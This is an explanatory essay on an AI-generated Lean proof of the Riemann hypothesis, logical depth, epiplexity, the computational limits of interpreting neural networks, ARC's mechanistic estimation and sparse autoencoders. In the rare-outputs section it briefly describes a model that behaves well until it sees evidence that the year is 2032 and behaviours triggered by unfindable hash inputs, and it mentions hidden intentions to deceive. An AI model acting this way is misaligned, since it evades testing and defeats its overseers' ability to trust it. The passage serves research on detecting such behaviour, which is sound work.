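The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 made mathematicians certain that it was true long before they understood why. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one vertical line. This function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of the proof's more than 175,000 files contained any comments.

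The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted it in less than 28 minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to read it.

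In his announcement, Alpöge said a written version of the proof would be 250,000 pages long, but he later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for anyone to read.

Mathematicians reacted to this as much as to the result. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted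 results by how well people had digested them and puts this one last.

Two months earlier, Sanderson (2026) had discussed the general problem in *If math is more than proof*. Many mathematicians regard proofs as a proxy for their real aim, human understanding, and a proof that comes without understanding is a poor proxy. Sanderson proposed giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as new proofs.

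On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter, rewritten version of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, and reports that the compact edition passed every check. Removing unused code from the original would have saved only about 8%, according to Jay, so nearly all of the reduction came from rewriting the argument.

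The edition for people is four times as long as the compact one. It has a clearer structure and, by Jay's account, extensive documentation and guides for the reader. Using even fewer symbols would probably have made the proof harder to follow.

Nobody knows how long a good human version would be. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor, which Computational Complexity discussed in September. Jay applied the ratio from the original release to the compact edition, using a figure of 250,000 pages, and got fewer than 1,300 pages. With 60,000 pages, though, the same method gives about 310. Both results are rough guesses, because a rewritten proof may need more or less commentary per line than the original.

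People can already follow the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, and it holds throughout ranges that start arbitrarily far out. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push such a sum above the limit, so there are none on that side. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none on the left either.

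The estimate itself is much harder to explain. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) also leaves out the proof of the central arithmetic bound. Both explain why the hypothesis would follow from such an estimate, but a reader who asks why the estimate is true still has to rely on the Lean code.

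## Why are trained neural networks short to specify but long to work out?

A short program and a collection of data determine all of a trained neural network's weights, but finding out what those weights are takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation can likewise be short to state but take a great deal of computation to use.

### Logical depth

Logical depth measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from its shortest descriptions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett treats the programs that output an object as competing explanations of how it came about. A shorter program is more plausible because it requires fewer arbitrary assumptions, and its running time is the length of the history it describes. Bennett set out the full theory in 1988.

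Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits. Any such program therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions. Each of these bits halves the plausibility of a quick origin, so with 20 bits of significance the chance of one is about one in a million.

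Without the significance level, depth would be the running time of the shortest program, and a trivial change could alter it completely. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while another has 1,001 bits and takes a thousand steps. The string would count as very deep, despite the quick program. Switching to a slightly different programming language could make the quick program the shorter one, and the depth would drop to about a thousand steps. With 20 bits of significance, the string isn't deep in either language, because the quick program is within 20 bits of the shortest.

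Four of Bennett's examples show how depth differs from description length:

| Object | Description length | Logical depth |
|:---|:---|:---|
| A long row of zeros | Tiny | Low: a short loop prints them quickly |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Low: the shortest program contains the tosses and prints them |
| The second million digits of π | Tiny | Possibly higher: the known short programs have to calculate them |
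| A genome | Large | Probably very high: it is hard to account for without a long evolution |

Random strings are incompressible but shallow. The digits of π look just as random, but they can be computed from a short description with some work. Nobody has proved that they are deep, and they can't be very deep, because a laptop can compute two million of them within seconds. Much of a genome's description length comes from accidents of evolution, while its depth comes from the long process that made it work. The case for that depth is based on biology rather than on a theorem.

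Depth is also different from age. A rock may be billions of years old, but if a computer could quickly simulate everything that happened to it, Bennett would call it shallow.

Under the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. Fast copying doesn't violate the law, because it starts from an object that is already deep. One bacterium can fill a flask of nutrients with descendants overnight, but the flask would take far longer to produce the first bacterium by itself. For the same reason, anyone can download a network's weights in minutes even if computing them took months.

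The depth of a single state doesn't show whether a process is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by how deep a process's states become, but rejected the idea. The colour of one cell in Rule 30 is a single bit, so it is never deep, however hard it is to find. Depth also allows a different shortest program for each state, while irreducibility concerns a single program that works for every step.

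### Depth and amount of structure

Two related measures are meant to separate an object's structure from its randomness, and both are description lengths rather than running times. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the description length of the simplest set in which the object is a typical member. A record of coin tosses is typical of the set of all strings of its length. That set takes only a few words to describe, so the record has low sophistication. The digits of π also have low sophistication, because a short program can specify a set that contains only them.

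Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd developed in the 1990s, is the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities. People have to decide to some extent which features count as regularities and which as accidents.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why sophistication is hard to use in practice. Chaitin's theorem shows that no formal system can prove that any particular string has a description length above a certain limit, often only a few thousand bits. Sophistication can't be much larger than description length, so nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication either. Sophistication also ignores running time, so an object that looks very complicated may have a simple description that would take too long for anyone to run.

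### The recipe for an open model

Training is a deterministic calculation, so it gives the same result whenever it is repeated with the same inputs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same network design, starting weights, training procedure and unlabelled examples. Once Alice sends Bob the labels, he can repeat the training and get exactly her trained weights, so she doesn't need to send them. A random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, can replace the list of starting weights. Their chips must also do the arithmetic in the same order, because the order affects rounding errors.

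Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its code, data and weights are all public. The smaller model has about 7 billion weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its main training data at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes. Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, according to a common rule of thumb that *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a dozen open models. Running the finished network takes about two.

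| Part of the 7-billion-weight model | Approximate size |
|:---|:---|
| Training code, allowing a million lines of 40 characters | 40 megabytes |
| Main training data | 23.7 terabytes |
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 14 gigabytes |
| Computation for the main training stage | 2.5 × 10²³ operations |
| Computation to process one token afterwards | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations |

A million lines is a generous allowance that includes the software libraries the training program uses. The program itself can be much shorter. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say the code for a network that learns to recognise objects takes under 100 lines.

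*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a training speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics chip. At that speed, a single chip would take about 24 years to process the main training data. The code is hundreds of times smaller than the weights, but getting from the code to the weights takes an enormous amount of computation.

### The data are not short

The whole recipe, including the training data, is much longer than the weights. Olmo 3's main training data take up about 1,700 times as much space as the finished network. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, the ratio is about 5,300. Even if a very good compressor needed only 3 bits per token, Olmo 3's data would take about 2.2 terabytes, about 160 times as much as the weights.

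A long training run alone doesn't show that the weights are deep. Depth depends on an object's shortest descriptions, and the training recipe isn't one of them because it includes terabytes of text. A program that contains the 14-gigabyte weights file and prints it is far shorter, and it runs quickly.

The first of two ways to rescue the claim is to treat the training data as given. Bennett calls an object deep relative to another if every nearly shortest program that computes the first from the second is slow. Given Olmo 3's data, the code and the seed are enough to specify the weights, and the known way to compute them is to train the network. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way.

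The second is to find a shorter description of the weights themselves. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) does this by describing how a "student" network learned, without listing the text it learned from. At each step, the student generates many possible training texts from a known random seed. A "teacher" network, trained on real data, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. The description records only which text the teacher picked, which takes few bits if the two networks make similar predictions. Anyone with the student's starting state and the list of picks can regenerate the texts, repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

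For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, this description takes roughly one bit per weight, and decoding it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. A program that prints the student's weights directly is fast but much longer than necessary, as expected of a deep object. Proving depth would require showing that every other fast program is also much longer than necessary.

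The result has other limits. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of these descriptions without writing them out, since choosing the texts in the most compact way could take far too long. The descriptions also describe the student, which only approximates a network trained in the usual way. Olmo 3's smaller model was trained on about 850 tokens per weight, so it may have stored more information in each weight.

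A few networks do have a short specification. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Its code, the rules and a seed specify its weights completely. Finzi and colleagues point out that by the standard of description length it learned almost nothing, although it plays better than any human and its weights take up megabytes. Training added thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips, which depth can measure but description length can't.

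### Is the recipe an explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least for now, the compact understanding people can have of a neural network is its recipe, which consists of its architecture, learning rule and objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). Students can learn these from a few pages of code and equations, and engineers can change them to build new systems. Someone who had only the trained weights and didn't know how training worked could do little with them beyond the original task.

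One reason to doubt that a trained network has a short description is that most of its content comes from the world. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instruction books. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones, and no general principle implies all of this.

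Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording argue that brains are different, since each cell may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists should concentrate on how brains learn.

But two models trained with the same recipe can behave differently. Suppose two companies use the same architecture, objective and learning rule but different medical texts, and only one of the resulting models recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The compact recipe is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Adding the data and the seed would distinguish the models, but the recipe would no longer be compact, and someone would still have to find out which texts mattered.

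By Woodward's standard, the full recipe would be an explanation, because one can change the data, retrain the network and see what happens. But each retraining of a model like Olmo 3 could take decades on one chip. The recipe gives no quick way to find out what the network learned. For example, reading the training code won't reveal whether the model can name the capital of Mongolia.

Researchers in neuroscience had already seen that complete records of a network might not be enough to understand it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses what it would mean to understand artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training history are known, and how few measurements that would take.

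Lillicrap and Kording's argument is most convincing against a short description that could replace the whole network, including its facts about balloons. It is weaker against short explanations of particular behaviours, such as how the small networks in the study by Gross and colleagues pick out the largest number. Lillicrap and Kording leave open that researchers may find a language for describing trained networks. They propose a demanding test for it, which is whether people could use the language to write a powerful network without training one.

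### Training is long, but one forward pass is short

Training a network is a separate computation from running it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs each one once per forward pass. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, but the work within a layer can happen largely in parallel. A network with 32 layers therefore does 32 rounds of work in a row, whether the question is easy or hard. A pass is still hard to follow, because those rounds can contain billions of operations.

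William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce its forward pass for inputs of any length. Every problem that such circuits can solve is in NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so if P and NC differ, no such transformer can do it in a single pass for rows and times of every size.

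Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so generating a thousand tokens with a 32-layer network runs 32,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve every problem in P if the number of intermediate tokens can grow as a power of the input's length. These theorems concern what some set of weights could do, and training may not find those weights.

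Training involves many more consecutive steps, because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. If each update used four million tokens, Olmo 3's main data would require about 1.5 million updates. But most of the 2.5 × 10²³ operations could still run in parallel on different chips. Bennett noted that an object's depth depends on whether one measures it on a serial or a parallel computer, and for neural networks the two figures differ greatly.

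### What an observer with limited computation can learn

Depth and sophistication both depend on the shortest descriptions of an object, even if nobody has the time to find or run them. Finzi and colleagues instead ask how much structure an observer with a limited amount of computation can find. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

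length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

where X is the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, or the amount of structure the observer can learn. The second is their time-bounded entropy, or the amount that still looks random.

Cellular automata show the difference between entropy and epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead from a random start. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour, so the pattern just moves sideways. The models learned this quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. They made no progress on Rule 30, so entropy was maximal and epiplexity was almost zero. They improved slowly but steadily with more computation on Rule 54, which produces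 small moving patterns that collide, and epiplexity was high.

We would expect these models to fail on Rule 30 if it is irreducible, but their failure shows only that they found no shortcut with the computation they had. In a separate test, models did learn to predict Rule 30 eight steps ahead.

To estimate epiplexity, researchers can train a network and add up how much its error on each new token exceeded its final error. If the difference averages 0.1 bits over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits. This rough method usually gives figures several times higher than the student-and-teacher method, which is more rigorous but slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both methods take too much computation to guide a network directly during training.

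Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in records of chess games and the least in small images, using the same limit on computation for all three. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. They suggest that the greater structure in text helps explain why training on it gives models broadly useful abilities, though high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any given task.

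The measure also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model given only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell, which lowers prices further. If the model is also given the simulator's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn.

Limited computation can also make the best description longer. Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of network on Rule 54. One predicted the final row directly, while the other worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct network did better. Its epiplexity rose with more computation, probably because it was learning more kinds of moving pattern and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply.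 That network had probably learned the rule itself, which is much shorter to describe but has to be applied repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues think such a drop is unusual. With natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect more computation to usually reveal more structure.

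## What can be known about a neural network without running it?

If neural networks are computationally irreducible, studying their internal parts may reveal little about what they will do. *The limited upside of interpretability* (Park, 2022) uses this argument against interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their weights and internal activity. Park compares an advanced AI system to an ecosystem. Ecologists can rarely predict what an invasive species will do, because too many interactions matter and the species changes its surroundings. Similarly, Park argues, the most efficient way to find out how an AI system will behave in an environment is to run it there. Simplified models can reliably predict only a few broad features.

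Wolfram has argued that training finds whatever happens to work, whether or not people can understand it. A network limited to methods people can understand would probably be less capable. If so, the most capable systems may be unable to meet a legal requirement for a full explanation of their decisions.

Park's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, whose failure Park blames on irreducibility. The example is a poor one because irreducibility rules out shortcuts, and the project was trying to build a simulation. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whom Park quotes, made a different objection, calling the attempt "radically premature". Nobody had the measurements needed to simulate a brain faithfully, but anyone who has a neural network's weights can already simulate the network perfectly.

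Three other AI safety researchers replied in the discussion under Park's essay. Erik Jenner pointed out that people can know AlphaZero will win a game of chess without knowing its moves. Someone who found a search procedure and a good method of scoring positions inside an unfamiliar network could guess that it plays well before seeing it play. Beth Barnes objected that the argument would also imply that people are unpredictable, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Richard Ngo noted that Park sometimes asks for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for predictions that are guaranteed to hold, which hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers.

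Park agreed that goals help to predict behaviour, but doubted that anyone could read them from a brain or a set of weights. Biologists know that evolution gave animals a drive to mate rather than a drive to have as many descendants as possible. They learned this from behaviour, including what people do when contraception is available, and still know little about which genes produce the drive. An intention to deceive might be just as hard to find in a network. Even someone who knew everything about the network would not know what environments it will operate in.

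With these answers, Park moved from arguing that no shortcut exists to arguing that researchers probably won't find one in time. The second claim is more plausible, but irreducibility does little to support it.

### Which questions need a shortcut

How much computation a shortcut would save depends on the question. A single forward pass gives a network's output for one input and takes little computation, so a shortcut would save little.

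An average over many inputs is also easy to measure. If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen questions, its success rate on the sample will usually be within one percentage point of its true rate, however many possible questions there are. Random sampling therefore takes far less computation than trying every input, but it doesn't explain the result. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing the model.

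Sampling misses outputs too rare to turn up in a feasible number of runs, and these outputs may become much more common once people use the model in new ways.

Long runs are hard to predict because each forward pass depends on the earlier ones and, for an AI agent, on how people and other programs respond. A way to predict outputs without running the network would be most useful for long runs and rare outputs.

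### The difficulty of finding circuits

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are sets of a network's units, or neurons, that produce some behaviour. They hope to find small circuits, because fifty neurons are easier to study than a million. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation this search takes in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer.

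One version of the problem is to find a circuit of at most k neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for one input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 neurons from 10,000. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P equals NP, no method can solve it quickly for every network.

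The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. This helps explain why circuits that pass tests on a set of examples sometimes fail on other inputs.

The search is probably hard even in simple networks. Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. For example, a method that takes 2^d × n steps for a network with d layers and n neurons would be practical for shallow networks of any width. Adolfi and colleagues showed that such a method probably doesn't exist for this problem, even if the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. They also ruled out, under standard assumptions, efficient methods that always find a circuit close to the smallest possible size. They obtained similar results for finding a small set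 of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Efficient methods exist for less demanding searches. One finds all the neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another. A second method finds a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. It switches off neurons one after another until the output changes, then switches the last one back on. But the circuit that remains may include thousands of neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which removes one component at a time, often succeeds because it finds circuits of this kind.

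These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, but trained networks may not be among them. Solving logical formulas is also NP-complete, yet programs can often solve very large ones, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit searches into formulas. They doubt that trained networks are generally easy to analyse, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That could also mean that the methods are poor. Researchers may also be able to calculate a network's average behaviour without finding a small circuit.

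### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center is trying to produce mechanistic estimates of a network's average behaviour, which are deduced from its weights instead of from sampled runs. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes random sampling as the standard to beat. If a network's output has variance V, the average over N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well with about as much computation as N runs. The method needs an explanation of the network's structure that is at most roughly as long as the list of weights.

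The principle requires the method to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers never assume that the cases they haven't examined resemble the ones they have. Suppose a network takes 100 binary digits as input, and we expect its average output to be 0 based on the available explanation, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, while a mechanistic method would count only the 100 known cases and give 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The mechanistic method doesn't extrapolate from the tests because, if the network does output 1 every time, something in its weights must be responsible, and the explanation should include it. The rule is meant for networks that might behave well when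 tested and badly otherwise.

Knowing a network's structure can save a lot of work. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about three million runs in total.

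The shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, a catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated. The same kind of error can arise with three coin tosses. The chance that the first and second are both heads is 1/4, and so is the chance for the second and third. Multiplying these gives a 1/16 chance of both events, but the true figure is 1/8 because both depend on the second toss. A good explanation would include such connections.

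ARC expects an algorithm rather than people to read these explanations, which may be as hard to understand as the network itself. If ARC succeeded, people would have reliable figures about a network without understanding why it behaves as it does.

The principle is compatible with irreducibility. Suppose a network's output depends on only ten of its 100 binary input digits, and the output for each of the 1,024 combinations of those ten was set by a coin toss. Knowing that the other 90 digits don't matter reduces the work, but finding the exact average still requires running all 1,024 cases. ARC's researchers aim only to match sampling in general because they expect some networks to have a patternless remainder like this. For trained networks, which have more structure, they hope to need much less computation than sampling does.

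A mechanistic estimate is also weaker than the proofs by Gross and colleagues, which had to allow for the worst case. Researchers making an estimate can assume that small leftover terms mostly cancel unless the explanation gives a reason to think otherwise. An estimate therefore takes less computation than a proof, but it comes with no guarantee for a particular network.

### Averages for random networks

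Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, like those a network has before training. Each network had n units in every layer. Given its weights, the task was to estimate the average of each output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

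Cumulant propagation describes the activity of each layer by a set of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the units' average activities. The second-order ones are the variances, which measure how much each unit varies, and the covariances, which measure how far pairs of units vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

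Suppose a unit multiplies two independent inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. If both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the total has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 before negative values are replaced. If the total follows a bell curve, the unit's output has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. These figures summarize the output across all possible inputs and can be calculated without running the network.

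The next layer is harder to analyze because its units add up numbers that are never negative, so their totals don't exactly follow a bell curve. But the sum of many weakly related numbers comes close to a bell curve, and it gets closer as layers have more units. The higher-order cumulants correct for most of the difference. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units per layer.

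This only works if the method calculates the variance of each unit more exactly than the covariance between different units, because in a wide network the covariances are small but the variances aren't. When Wu and colleagues left out this refinement and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

The best version of the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor of about n, the number of units per layer. For an expected squared error of ε², the number of operations is proportional to n²/ε² for sampling and n/ε² for the method. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, matching the accuracy of a million random runs would take roughly 10⁹ operations per layer instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, fairly high accuracy and units that apply a polynomial rather than setting negative totals to zero.

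Wu and colleagues also tested the method on networks with the usual kind of unit and 256 units per layer. They compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion random runs. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method needed about a thousandth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, it usually needed between a hundredth and a tenth, and sometimes less. Sampling that spreads the inputs evenly improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of ten.

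The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often takes longer than sampling because nobody has yet optimized the code for the hardware.

### Rare outputs

Mechanistic estimates may be most valuable for outputs that are too rare to sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it has evidence that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could give it news articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Someone who could examine the network's internals might find the part that checks the year without needing a convincing article.

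The trigger for bad behaviour could even be an input that nobody can construct. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. The function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a long row of zeros. If a model misbehaved only on such texts, testers might never find one. But the model's structure might still show that the bad behaviour exists and how likely it is.

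Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the top choice of small transformers with one to four layers. The tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. Importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that selection, worked best. If the chosen inputs make the output a thousand times as common, each occurrence counts for about a thousandth as much.

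The best method that used internal activity came second, well ahead of plain sampling. It splits the activity of the last hidden layer into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so 100,000 runs yield ten billion artificial cases. The method assumes the two parts are independent and ignores the earlier layers.

Cumulant propagation uses every layer and does much better, though so far only in random networks. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer of their four-layer networks so that each unit gave 1 if its total exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They then estimated how often a unit would give 1. With the computation needed for 5,695 random runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it outperformed all the alternatives down to about one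 in 57 million.

### Deep and trained networks

The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In tests, the squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, so doubling the depth multiplied the error by about eight when K was 3. Sampling's accuracy doesn't depend on depth. With eight hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. ARC has since opened a public competition to find better methods for random networks of about this size, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *ARC's research agenda* (2026).

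Language models raise another difficulty, because their attention heads use softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) presents a similar method that tracks averages and covariances. Kuang and Lin note that extending it to softmax appears to be an open problem.

Training is a more serious obstacle because it can create strong patterns among many units at once, which a method that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss. Cumulant propagation works because random weights rarely produce such patterns. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights changed.

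ARC plans to update its explanation of a network after each training step, noting new structure as it appears. One reason is that the finished weights may not be enough to explain the network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated, which means rewritten so that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading the code than from running it. If someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, nobody could feasibly find the structure by studying them, but a record of how they were produced might still reveal it.

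Progress on trained networks has been slow. In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial case that needs an explanation of structure. He added that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that explaining anything interesting would require deciding how to divide an explanation's limited length among everything a network has learned. He thought this would be extremely hard. A later reply describes a newer plan that may avoid the problem. In that plan, the estimate depends on how much computation is available.

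Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The plan requires that finding the explanation take about as much work as training the network did, and he gives this less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

The Alignment Research Center expects the behaviour of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder to estimate than that of networks whose layers all have separate random weights. Reusing even random weights can produce complicated structure, and recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation. A language model also uses the same weights for every token it writes, so estimating its behaviour over thousands of tokens would probably involve the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues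 suggest cellular automata as another test of the matching sampling principle, because their average behaviour also comes from applying one rule repeatedly.

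## How much of a network's behaviour do present explanations leave over?

Every current method of explaining a trained network leaves a residual, the part of the network's activity or performance that the explanation does not reproduce. Researchers can measure this residual by comparing the network's internal activity with a reconstruction of it, by replacing that activity with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the network performs, or by tracing an output backwards and adding up the influence of the parts they cannot interpret. These measures can give very different figures for the same network.

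### Sparse autoencoders

Explaining a network unit by unit works poorly because most units respond to several unrelated things. The usual theory, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to recover these directions.

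The activity of one layer for one token is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and sets all but the k largest to zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few features are active at once, people can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as a particular word or a sentiment.

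The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

average of |x − x̂|² ÷ average of |x − x̄|²,

where x̄ is the average activity. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always guessing the average.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. The error fell as they added features, but the formula they used to describe this trend fitted the results much better when it included a floor, an amount of error that no number of extra features would remove. For autoencoders with 128 features active at a time, the estimated floor is about 18% of the variance. By the same formula, an autoencoder with 16 million features would leave about 23% unexplained, and doubling the features would reduce that by less than one percentage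 point. Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from unstructured noise or from structure that sparse features can't capture.

Gao and colleagues also put the reconstruction into GPT-4 in place of the layer's real activity. By one common measure, this preserved 98.2% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. But that measure compares the result with wiping out the layer, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. They preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts equally well. With this one layer replaced, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its training computation, though such a model already has many of GPT-4's abilities because progress slows late in training.

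A small error doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could have one for every possible state of the layer. It would reconstruct every state perfectly without explaining anything, like Chaitin's program that just contains the data.

### Dark matter

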